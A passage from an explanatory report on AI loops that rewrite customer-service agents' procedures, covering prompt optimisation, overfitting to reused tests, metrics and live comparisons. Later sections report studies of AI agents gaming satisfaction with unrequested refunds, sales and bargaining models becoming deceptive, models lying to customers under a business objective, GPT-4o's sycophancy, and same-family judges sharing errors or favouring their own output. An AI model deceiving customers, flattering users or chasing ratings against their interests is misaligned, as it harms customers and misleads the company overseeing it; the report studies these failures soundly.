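| 3 | Otherwise, refund the price of the plan. If the price is above $200, hand the conversation to a person instead. | Unchanged |

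The edit fixes the conversation that exposed the fault. The customer signed up three years ago and last paid ten days ago, so the agent now refunds the $120. But another customer first bought a $120 plan five months ago and added $15 of extra storage last week. Under the old procedure, the agent would correctly refuse to refund this customer's plan, but under the new one it finds last week's storage payment and refunds the $120.

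The regression set determines whether the loop catches this. Tests A to D from the invented company's suite all pass, because the only payment on those accounts is for the plan. With only those tests, the second agent would stop there and present the draft as tested. If the set includes a customer who has bought extra storage, that test fails, and the second agent can then change "the customer's latest payment" to "the latest renewal of the plan", which handles both kinds of customer correctly.

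An employee in billing might notice the problem immediately, because they see payments for storage every day. Someone who had read only the complaint could easily write the same faulty edit, and would be unlikely to find the mistake without a regression set.

### Reflective prompt optimisation

The general method behind such loops is reflective prompt optimisation, in which a language model reads records of an AI system's attempts, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the system's instructions. A widely used version, GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), is designed for any system that runs on written prompts.

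GEPA starts with one set of instructions and two sets of examples, one for learning and one for selection. It runs the system on a few learning examples and collects the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the grader. A language model reads these and rewrites part of the instructions. GEPA then tests the new version on the same examples. If the score improves, GEPA adds the version to a pool of candidates and scores it on the whole selection set. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA selects the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

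Written feedback is more useful here than a score alone. The model can work out the edit almost directly from "failed because the agent counted from the plan's start date", but it can infer little from "failed".

GEPA also chooses which candidate to revise from all those that do best on at least one selection example, leaving out any that another candidate makes redundant. It more often picks those that lead on many examples. A draft that handles expensive refunds unusually well can therefore be kept despite a mediocre average score and contribute to later drafts. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best candidate.

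Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2% on questions it had not used for learning or selection. With a smaller model, it outperformed a form of reinforcement learning that used about six times as many attempts. The tasks included mathematics, answering questions from several documents and following instructions, but not customer service.

*Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) describes how Decagon applied GEPA to a model that checks conversations for made-up or inconsistent answers. It worked well with 20 to 100 examples. With 500, the instructions were 75% longer than with 50 and performance on separate examples fell by 2%, because the optimiser added rules for individual odd cases. Limiting the instructions to 1,500 characters cut them to about a quarter of their unrestricted length and reduced performance by only 0.8%. Wang also found that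 the model rewriting the instructions has to be strong, as GPT-4o-mini left them almost unchanged.

### Why the winning draft looks better than it is

Revising until the tests pass overstates the gain, even when every test is correct. Suppose the customer agent passes 80% of conversations, and the second agent writes ten edits that have no effect. It tests each edit on 100 fresh conversations. Each edit's expected score is 80%, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best of the ten edits will appear to gain about six points.

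A loop that stops at the first good result has the same problem. If the second agent keeps drafting until an edit scores at least 85%, each worthless edit has about a 13% chance of reaching that score, and ten attempts give a 75% chance that at least one will. With 400 conversations per edit, the chance over ten attempts falls to about 6%, though more attempts would raise it again.

A second agent needs little time to draft an edit, so it can make many more attempts than a person would. Picking an edit because it scored well makes the result too high on average, since some of that score is luck. The same thing happens when an employee keeps adjusting the wording until the score improves, but not when they write one edit and test it once.

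In practice, a loop reuses its tests, so a draft that scores well by luck becomes the starting point for the next one, and the edits gradually fit those particular tests. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by having small models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions and solving arithmetic problems. They scored every final version on 600 separate items. The loop's own final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it reused 16 tests, and 1 to 5 points too high when it reused 256. GEPA's measured gain was as much as 26 points too high with 16 selection items.

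Most of the edits in these loops were also harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. A procedure that a company has maintained for a year is more like the later versions than the one-sentence original, so many of the second agent's edits will probably make it worse.

### Held-out tests

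To remedy this, the company sets aside some held-out tests before drafting starts and hides their contents and results from the second agent. After the agent settles on a draft, the company runs the old and new procedures on these tests once. The agent could not have picked the draft because it happened to do well on them, so luck is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it.

By this definition, Autopilot's standing set of several hundred conversations isn't held out, because the results feed back into the next draft. It can still catch regressions, but a draft's score on it will tend to be too high. Jiang doesn't mention another set whose results aren't used for drafting.

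Hu and Tang tried the remedy by scoring the original and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the overstatement on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A company that wants to detect a gain of two or three points therefore needs many more than 64 held-out tests. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting edits, but these did not reliably produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher.

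An overstated gain can still be partly real. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimiser chose its winner on only 24 tasks. The winner's score on those tasks was 0.034 higher than its held-out score in one run and 0.160 higher in another. The instructions also contained memorised answers. The agent still improved on the held-out tasks in all three runs.

A held-out set starts to influence the drafting once the company rejects a draft for its result on that set and the second agent tries again. After ten such rounds, it is just another selection set. A company with steady traffic can replace it with new tests built from recent conversations. Walker's operators similarly run the agent on fresh conversations after each round of fixes.

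The held-out set also has to cover topics other than the one being fixed. Two hundred refund conversations could show that the new refund rule works, but not whether the edit changed how the agent handles cancellations.

### When patches contradict one another

A loop that starts from individual bad conversations tends to produce narrow patches. Each patch adds a line for the case that failed, passes its tests and stays in the procedure. Lin reports that Decagon's second agent now writes 70% of the procedure lines that its clients' production teams merge, so patches can accumulate faster than when people wrote them all.

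Suppose the second agent fixes the earlier case of the customer with two plans by adding "Ask which plan the customer means." A month later, customers complain about having to repeat themselves, so the second agent adds "Never ask for information that is already on the account." Each line fixes the conversations that prompted it, but the two conflict when a customer with two plans writes "you charged me again, I want it back", because both plans are on the account. The customer agent may ask which plan the customer means in one conversation and guess in the next.

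If the regression set contains the earlier complaint about two plans, it may reveal the conflict, but it may also miss it, since a customer agent that guesses will sometimes guess right. Testing each patch separately is even less likely to work, because an edit that appears harmless by itself can matter once three other edits are in place. In the *DAAF* experiments, 11.36% of replacements changed the result when made alone, and 31.02% did when combined with others.

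Even irrelevant text can interfere with a rule. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. Facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins reduced GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Ordinary patches won't be nearly as harmful as text selected to cause failures, but the result is a reason to be wary of long procedures full of exceptions.

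Software can find some conflicts without running a conversation. Andrews's *Use Fin Operator for procedures* says that Operator can check procedures for steps that no conversation can reach and conditions that can never be true. It would probably catch a rule for refunds that are both below $100 and above $200. The two lines about asking are harder to catch, because each makes sense and a conversation can reach both. To find the conflict, a reader has to think of a customer with two plans. An employee who reads the whole procedure might think of that case, but someone who sees only the newest line probably won't.

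It also helps if the second agent can delete lines as well as add them. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent improving another model's prompt noticed that rules for particular subjects helped on the examples it was learning from but hurt on others. It recorded this as a lesson and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt. At the invented company, one rule could replace both lines about asking: "If only one of the customer's plans renewed in the last 30 days, assume they mean that one. If several did, ask which."

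## What counts as an improvement

Held-out tests can show that a new procedure passes more test cases than the old one. Judging whether it leaves customers better off requires data from real conversations, and the answer depends on what the company measures. The usual measures are the resolution rate, the number of handoffs avoided, customer satisfaction, whether the outcome was correct under the company's policy, and cost. A second agent that drafts edits to improve only one of these measures will sometimes make another worse.

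### Five measures

The resolution rate depends on each company's counting rule, so the same conversation could count as resolved at Fin and unresolved at Zendesk. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours of receiving it. If a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, the conversation therefore counts as resolved and the client pays $0.99. Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk counts a chat as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI has judged the agent's response relevant.

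Handoffs are easier to count but harder to interpret. Companies often report the share of conversations that never reached a person, called containment or deflection. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* criticises containment because it includes customers who get a vague answer and leave, though Fin's own assumed resolutions can include the same customers. Decagon's *Deflection rate* defines deflection more strictly, requiring that the issue be resolved, but says a common shortcut is to check that no ticket reaches human staff within 24 to 72 hours. It also warns that deflection can stay high while fewer problems get solved.

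Satisfaction scores usually come from a survey or a grader such as Fin's CX Score. Alcobaça and colleagues explain that the bank Nubank asks customers whether they would recommend the service, then subtracts the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters.

To judge whether an outcome was correct, someone has to compare it with the account and the policy. This takes more work than the other measures, but no other measure reliably detects a wrongful refusal that the customer accepts without complaint.

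Decagon estimates that a contact costs $8 to $15 when a person handles it and $0.10 to $1.00 when it is automated. It calculates that a company with 100,000 contacts a month saves $70,000 to $140,000 for each extra percentage point of deflection. That figure is about ten times too high, because one point is 1,000 contacts, which would save roughly $7,000 to $15,000. The estimate also leaves out the cost of mistakes. One $120 refund that the company didn't owe cancels the savings from at least eight avoided handoffs.

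The table shows how three conversations at the invented company would score, using a counting rule like Fin's.

| Conversation | Resolved | Handoff avoided | Customer's rating | Correct under the policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $120 plan renewed ten days ago. The agent refuses a refund and the customer closes the window. | Yes | Yes | None | No | Under $1, and the company keeps $120 it owes |
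| A $120 plan renewed 31 days ago. The customer complains and the agent pays. | Yes | Yes | 5 out of 5 | No | Under $1, plus $120 it didn't owe |
| A $480 plan renewed last week. The agent passes the request to a person, who pays. | No | No | 4 out of 5 | Yes | $8 to $15, plus $480 it owed |

The agent handled only the third conversation correctly, yet that conversation scored worst on resolution and handoffs. A second agent trying to raise the resolution rate would have no reason to fix the mistake in the first conversation, and it would have an incentive to delete the $200 rule that the agent followed in the third.

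Counting only unnecessary transfers avoids some of this. In the tests that Alcobaça and colleagues describe for Nubank's card-management agent, a language model uses the trace to classify each transfer to a person as necessary or unnecessary. The transfer of the $480 request wouldn't count against the agent. Fin similarly charges for a handoff that the client wrote into a procedure but not for one that the customer demanded.

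The rule for counting resolutions matters more when it also determines the client's bill. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* acknowledges a conflict of interest when the client pays per resolution and the vendor's AI decides which conversations the vendor's agent resolved. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) complained about a related rule. Intercom had announced that a conversation wouldn't count as resolved if an employee replied after the AI agent, then corrected itself to say that it does count unless the customer asked for more help.

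### The published results

OpenAI reports that its improvement loop reduced handoffs on its English-language support line by 15 percentage points in ten days, and that the line now resolves 75% of issues without a person. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, the starting handoff rate or the date of the 75% figure. If that figure dates from just after the change and every unresolved call went to a person, handoffs fell from about 40% to 25%.

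A fall that large in ten days is unlikely to be chance on a busy line, but the edits may not have caused all of it. The callers' problems could have changed, for instance if an outage had led to many complaints in the first few days that only a person could settle. OpenAI's launch team was also working on the deployment, so the team and the second agent share credit for the result.

The figure also doesn't show whether callers got better service. An edit that lets the agent look up an invoice reduces handoffs because callers no longer need a person for that. An edit that makes the agent suggest two more solutions before every transfer also reduces handoffs, partly because some callers hang up. OpenAI says the line met or exceeded its benchmarks for human support staff within weeks of launch, which is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't name the benchmarks or report how many callers hung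 up or called again.

Decagon's main result comes from an unnamed company among the 50 largest in the US. Lin reports that Autopilot raised the customer agent's resolution rate there from 30% to 55% in six weeks, through a series of edits that each added one or two points. Customer satisfaction also rose, although Lin gives no figure. That makes it less likely that the resolution rate rose because more customers gave up, but if only some customers answered the survey, those who gave up may be missing from it.

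Lin describes no comparison group for this result either. According to *Deflection rate*, an entry in Decagon's own glossary, new deployments commonly start with 30% to 40% of contacts deflected and reach 60% to 75% within three to six months, as companies teach the agent to handle more kinds of request. At that pace, a typical deployment would gain roughly 7 to 16 points in six weeks. Deflection isn't quite the same as resolution, and Lin doesn't say whether this deployment was new. If it was, a good part of the 25 points might have come without Autopilot, though probably with more work by people. Decagon also chose this company as an example, so other clients may have gained less.

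A fall in handoffs can be hard to interpret, even in a small example. One client's customer agent was too quick to hand customers who were locked out of their accounts to human staff. Autopilot changed the procedure so that the agent first tried other solutions from the knowledge base. Deflection rose by 19.4% in the edited part of the procedure and 4.2% in the whole procedure. Lin treats this as an improvement, and it may well be, since most people would rather recover an account at once than wait for an employee. But a customer who reads three help articles and gives up is usually counted as deflected too. To find out whether the change helped, the client could check how many of these customers logged in within the next day.

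Decagon also measures whether its clients keep the edits. Lin compared each procedure before an edit, just after it and in its current form. Over longer periods, less than 15% of changes were completely reversed or removed, which Decagon presents as more than 85% of updates still being live after 30 days. However, just under half of the changes were fully intact after the first week, so probably at least two in five of the edits that count as live have since been altered.

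Lin's explanation is that teams build on Autopilot's work. That is plausible, but a client might also rewrite an edit because it was half wrong. An edit can also survive because nobody has looked at it since. The invented company's original refund rule, for example, would have stayed unchanged until someone noticed the complaints. To interpret the 15%, readers would also need the rate for edits that people wrote, which Lin doesn't give.

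### A randomised live comparison

A before-and-after figure mixes the effect of an edit with the effects of everything else that changed in the same period. A randomised live comparison separates them by running the old and new versions at the same time and assigning customers to one or the other at random. An outage or a price rise that changes what customers ask about then affects both groups alike. Any difference between the groups comes from the edit or from chance, and the company can calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

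In a live test, it is better to assign each customer to one version of the agent than to assign each conversation separately. Suppose the old version wrongly refuses a refund, and the customer comes back the next day and gets the new version. The customer is angry and the conversation ends with a handoff, which counts against the new version even though the old one made the mistake. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows (2026)* describes live tests that assign whole customers. The same pool of employees, with the same staffing, takes the handoffs from both groups. Before relying on the results, the researchers checked that the groups had similar traffic and handoff rates in the period before the test.

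The invented company also has to choose a measure that the edit can change. Suppose it runs its corrected refund procedure against the old one for a month, with about 1,000 refund conversations each. The old version would wrongly refuse about 50 refunds and the new one none. Anyone who compared the refusals with the billing records would see the difference immediately.

The correction would be less obvious in the resolution rate. Even if every wrongful refusal counted as unresolved, so that the correction raised the rate for refunds from 60% to 65%, a test of this size would detect the rise only about 64% of the time. The correction would raise the rate for all 100,000 conversations by at most 0.1 points, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.3 points between two random halves, so a client that judged every edit by its overall resolution rate would reject this one.

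Decagon's steps of one or two points are also small. With a resolution rate near 50%, a company needs about 9,800 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point rise, and about 39,000 for a one-point rise. A very large company has that much traffic, but many clients don't.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports an eight-day test of a company's newly trained agent against its older scripted bot, with more than 17,000 conversations in each group. The new agent handled 80.8% of its conversations without human help, compared with 63.3% for the bot, and employees spent 34% less time per conversation. The new agent had one tool that the bot lacked, but used it in only 2% of conversations, so the tool can explain at most 2 percentage points of the 17.5-point difference.

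Customers asked for a person 11.8% of the time with the bot and 11.7% with the agent, which suggests that the agent didn't achieve its gain by driving more customers to seek help elsewhere. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent, at 4.38 compared with 4.45. If the gain and the drop in satisfaction are larger than chance would produce, the experiment can show that the agent caused both, but the company still has to decide whether the gain is worth the drop.

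The other experiment shows that the size of an improvement depends on what a company counts. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration (2026)* compares two versions of an assistant, with about 1,300 users each. Replies that transferred a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of turns, and replies that offered a transfer fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. A vendor that reported only these replies could have claimed to cut escalations by more than half, but the proportion of users' contacts that ended with a person barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

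Fin's experience suggests that most edits don't help. According to episode notes for the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Fin tests even one-character changes to its prompts this way, and regards a success rate of 20% to 30% as healthy. In one test, Fin deliberately made the agent slower and positive feedback went up, although the answers were no better. In another, the agent saw more of the conversation's history and became more helpful, but it also made more promises it couldn't keep, which Fin would have missed if it had looked only at helpfulness. Fin corrected the prompt and kept most of the gain.

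An edit still needs to be tried after a language model has judged it. *A/B Agent (2026)* describes an AI agent that proposes strategies for an industrial system outside customer service, and live tests are used to find out which ones work. A model's overall scores for the proposals correlated with the live results at 0.67. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and live results across five deployments at Nubank. Both findings support using offline scores to decide which edits to try on customers first.

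The products already have tools for live comparisons. Fin's lets companies compare resolution, escalation and satisfaction before a change reaches everyone, according to Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases*. The vendors' headline figures would be much more informative if they came from such comparisons and if the comparisons also counted repeat contacts and checked a sample of outcomes. The count should cover every channel, because a customer who gives up on the chat may phone.

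Some harm appears only after a test ends. A two-week comparison would record the five-star rating from the customer who was wrongly told 60 days, but not the customer's later dispute on day 45.

### Agents that learn what earns a good score

An agent that learns from satisfaction scores can raise them in ways the company wouldn't want. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. They gave agents a record of past actions and the feedback each had received, then a new request. In the customer-service cases, refunds had tended to earn high ratings, and an agent could then offer a refund nobody had asked for. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past feedback against the interests of the customer or the company in more than 60% of the cases. No model did so without the record.

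The researchers wrote these records by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so the 60% doesn't predict how often agents take it in ordinary traffic. They also let one agent build its own record over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well until about the sixtieth, then suddenly got worse, shortly after it gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. This is one illustrative case, with only ten test questions at each stage. Telling agents to treat the record as reference material reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

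Shao and colleagues studied agents that consult their own past, but a second agent that rewrites another agent's procedure can have much the same evidence. At the invented company, customers give high ratings when they get a refund and low ones when they are refused one on day 31. A second agent told to raise satisfaction could reasonably draft the line "If the customer is upset about the deadline, offer a refund as a courtesy." Satisfaction, resolution and handoffs would all improve, and a randomised comparison would confirm it. Only the cost of refunds or a check against the policy would show the problem.

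An agent trained to increase sales may become less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for real products. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. After one form of this training, simulated customers preferred pitches from one of the models, Llama, to those from its untrained version 55.9% of the time, and human participants did so 56.2% of the time. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one of the paper's examples, a pitch for a watch case mentions "soft and flexible silicone material", but the product's description doesn't mention silicone.

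Llama's misleading pitches increased by 14% after training, but that is only about three more in every thousand. At 100,000 conversations a month, it would mean 300 more misled customers. The other model, Qwen, also misrepresented products more often after training even though it barely sold better, so the increase wasn't simply a by-product of better sales. The effect is real but uneven, since training made Llama's posts more accurate in a separate social media task.

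Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) later found a larger effect in bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, they trained a small model to maximise its profit when haggling over goods such as rice and soap, without rewarding deception. The trained model got better prices, but a language model given both sides' limits rated it up to 0.72 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer had been willing to pay. A support agent wouldn't necessarily change as much, because bargainers commonly hide their limits and the untrained models were already misleading.

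A second agent changes written instructions, not the model itself, so another experiment is more relevant. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives (2026)* tested 18 models in eight areas of customer service, including refunds and subscription cancellations. The researchers first checked that the model knew what the customer was owed under the policy. They then gave it a private business objective, such as avoiding paying a cash refund "by any means available", without telling it to lie. On average, the models made false claims to about a quarter of the customers who were owed something. GPT-5.5 never did, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half of the conversations.

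The researchers also trained one small model to favour the company, and this didn't clearly increase its lying. Training it to give customers what they were owed reduced its lying rate from 51% to 40%. So pressure to favour the company doesn't always make a model less honest, at least with this amount of training. But one paragraph in the instructions made several models lie. If a second agent was meant to reduce refund costs and added "Keep refunds to a minimum" to the procedure, the effect could depend heavily on the customer agent's model.

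Complaints might not expose such lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers detected 72% of the false claims when they began with little trust in the agent and 32% when they began with high trust. Real customers may detect more or fewer, but those who believe a false refusal have no reason to give a low rating because of it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests and a live comparison, but the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

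The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they didn't name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company chose the measurements over the testers' vague impression and released the update.

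OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a comment on his blog, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was following automated tests and live comparisons over its testers' judgment.

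The live comparison probably measured what users liked in the short term correctly, but it didn't measure whether the answers were good for them. A larger or longer comparison with the same measures might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The testers noticed something that none of the measures covered.

This doesn't mean human impressions are generally more reliable than measurements. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and a company that blocked every change somebody disliked would release very few. The testers' unease justified a delay to find out what was bothering them. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and now promises to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the live comparison looks good. A support company could similarly have an experienced employee read 30 conversations from the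 new version before its general release. It could then treat a comment like "this feels pushy" as a reason to look further.

The comparison with procedure edits has limits. OpenAI retrained a model, which can change its behaviour on any subject in ways that nobody can see by inspecting the model. An edit to a refund procedure is a few lines of text that apply mainly to refunds, and a manager can read them and see that they offer money to anyone who complains. The invented company can also check whether each refund was correct by comparing it with its policy and billing records, but OpenAI had no record it could use to check how much agreement was too much.

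The parallel is closer for edits to the agent's general tone, which affect every conversation and have no correct answer in the records, and when a company approves many edits in a short time. Decagon's client needed between 13 and 25 edits to gain its 25 points, and each could look beneficial on its own even if together they made the agent reluctant to let anyone go. To detect this, the client would have to compare the current agent with the version from before the whole series, not just with last week's. It might also have to look harder than OpenAI, which recognised its mistake within two days of a release to all of ChatGPT, whereas the loop that Autopilot found at Perpay had been sending customers to human staff for months.

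## Whether the checks are independent of the agent that proposes the change

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery because none of them checked for it. Even a test that checks for the right problem can pass a bad change if the test and the change contain the same mistake.

In an earlier example, the second agent drafted a refund rule that counted from "the customer's latest payment" when the company meant the latest renewal of the plan. Suppose the agent had misread the policy that way and wrote a test based on the same misreading. The simulated customer's plan renewed five months ago, but they bought $15 of extra storage last week and now want $120 back for the plan. The second agent enters a $120 refund as the expected outcome. The test passes because the customer agent pays the refund and the records match the expected outcome.

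The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A check catches an error only if the checker doesn't share it.
2. The second agent often writes the tests, drafts the fix and grades the result.
3. The second agent may run on the same family of models as the customer agent.
4. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Errors that the checker shares

A checker can sometimes catch errors it is prone to making itself, so the claim that it must not share the error is too strong if taken literally. People find mistakes in their own writing the next morning, and a language model that miscounts the days since a renewal will often count them correctly on a second try. Checking can also be easier than answering, because the second agent has the trace and no customer is waiting. Decagon's second agent improved its own simulations by criticising them.

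A model that rechecks its own work is good at catching slips, because they vary from one attempt to the next. It is much worse at catching its own misreading of a policy, because it will probably read the same sentence the same way again. The importance of an independent check therefore depends on how many errors repeat in this way.

Suppose the customer agent gives a wrong answer in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations. One checker misses a tenth of these errors at random. For a second checker, half of the errors are undetectable, and it misses a tenth of the rest.

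| | Misses a tenth at random | Never sees half, misses a tenth of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Errors left after one checker | 500 (0.5%) | 2,750 (2.75%) |
| Errors left after a second checker of the same kind | 50 (0.05%) | 2,525 (2.53%) |

In the right-hand column, the second checker catches almost no additional errors because it misses the same kinds as the first. A much weaker reviewer that misses different kinds would catch more of the remaining errors. For example, an employee who misses half of all errors at random would cut the 2,750 remaining errors to 1,375. No employee can read 100,000 conversations, but the same reasoning applies to a sample or a list of proposals.

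Blind spots also give a company less reason to trust a draft that has passed. Suppose 20% of drafts are faulty and all sound drafts pass. If 10% of the faulty drafts also pass, 2.4% of the drafts that pass are faulty. If 55% of the faulty drafts pass, as with the checker in the right-hand column, that share rises to 12%.

A company would notice that its checker missed 55% of errors only if it tested the checker on errors that someone else had found. If the test set consists of errors that a similar model flagged, the checker will seem to miss only a tenth. The company can instead collect errors from billing audits, repeat contacts and complaints, then count how many the checker had passed. Out of 40 such errors, the checker in the left-hand column would have missed about 4 and the one in the right-hand column about 22, so even a small collection can reveal a high miss rate.

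### When one agent writes both the fix and the tests

The products fit this premise well. Lorikeet's Coach and Decagon's second agent both write simulations and revise the instructions being tested.

A product can write its tests in a separate model call that doesn't include the draft. The closest measurement of how much this separation helps comes from programming. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) put a faulty program into a conversation as though the model had just written it, then asked the model for tests. Across five models, the tests caught about 14% of the faults on average, compared with about 25% when the same models wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone.

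Asking the models to reason step by step before writing the tests didn't close the gap. Another technique made Claude Haiku 4.5 write almost twice as many tests, but they still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Adding the description made little difference once a model had the program, which suggests that the model treated the program's behaviour as correct.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model read a program that compared two pieces of text incorrectly, then wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Test E in the refund suite has the same defect, because its expected outcome came from what the faulty agent did.

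A fresh session is therefore an easy improvement, but it still missed three-quarters of the faults. That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Konstantinou and colleagues left out easy faults and used mostly small models. But in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), the generated tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs that triggered the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour. The paper concludes that people still need to check the expected results.

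A fresh session also needs an independent source for its tests. In these experiments, the task description was separate from the program and existed before it. At many companies, the procedure is the only written record of the refund policy. If the second agent has just rewritten that procedure, a fresh session can only base its tests on the new text, including any mistake in it. An employee who writes a fix and then its test can also repeat a mistake, but may remember the policy from before anyone wrote it down.

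### How often language models make the same mistakes

Given the third premise, an easy remedy would be to check the customer agent with another company's model. Fin, for example, uses Claude to check an agent that runs on Fin's own models. This helps only to the extent that models from different companies make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure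 and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability increased.

Kim and colleagues also studied models that mark other models' answers against their own. Such a model accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, so it overrates less accurate models, especially related ones. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong. A second agent would therefore tend to overrate a customer agent weaker than itself.

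Later studies estimate how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

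When all nine judge models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike.

People share errors too. Two support employees who learned the refund rule from the same outdated training document will approve the same wrong refusals. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three sets of questions. This comparison favours people, because the human votes came from the same pool of labels that defined the right answers.

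Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that level, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. The earlier table's assumption that a checker can't detect half the errors is therefore plausible. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

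Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right will be marked wrong. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges got those pairs right, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36 between judges whose real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found little effect, but they tested weaker models, which made so many errors of their own that a few wrong reference answers hardly mattered.

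Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than with each other. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so checkers need to be accurate as well as different from each other. On a harder set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three models.

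A company that switches to another supplier's model will keep many of the shared errors, so the conclusion largely holds even where the premise about model families is false.

### Graders that favour output like their own

A grader can also be too lenient toward answers like those it would write. This bias is hard to measure, because a model's high ratings of its own answers may be accurate.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the difference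 was about half as large. It persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

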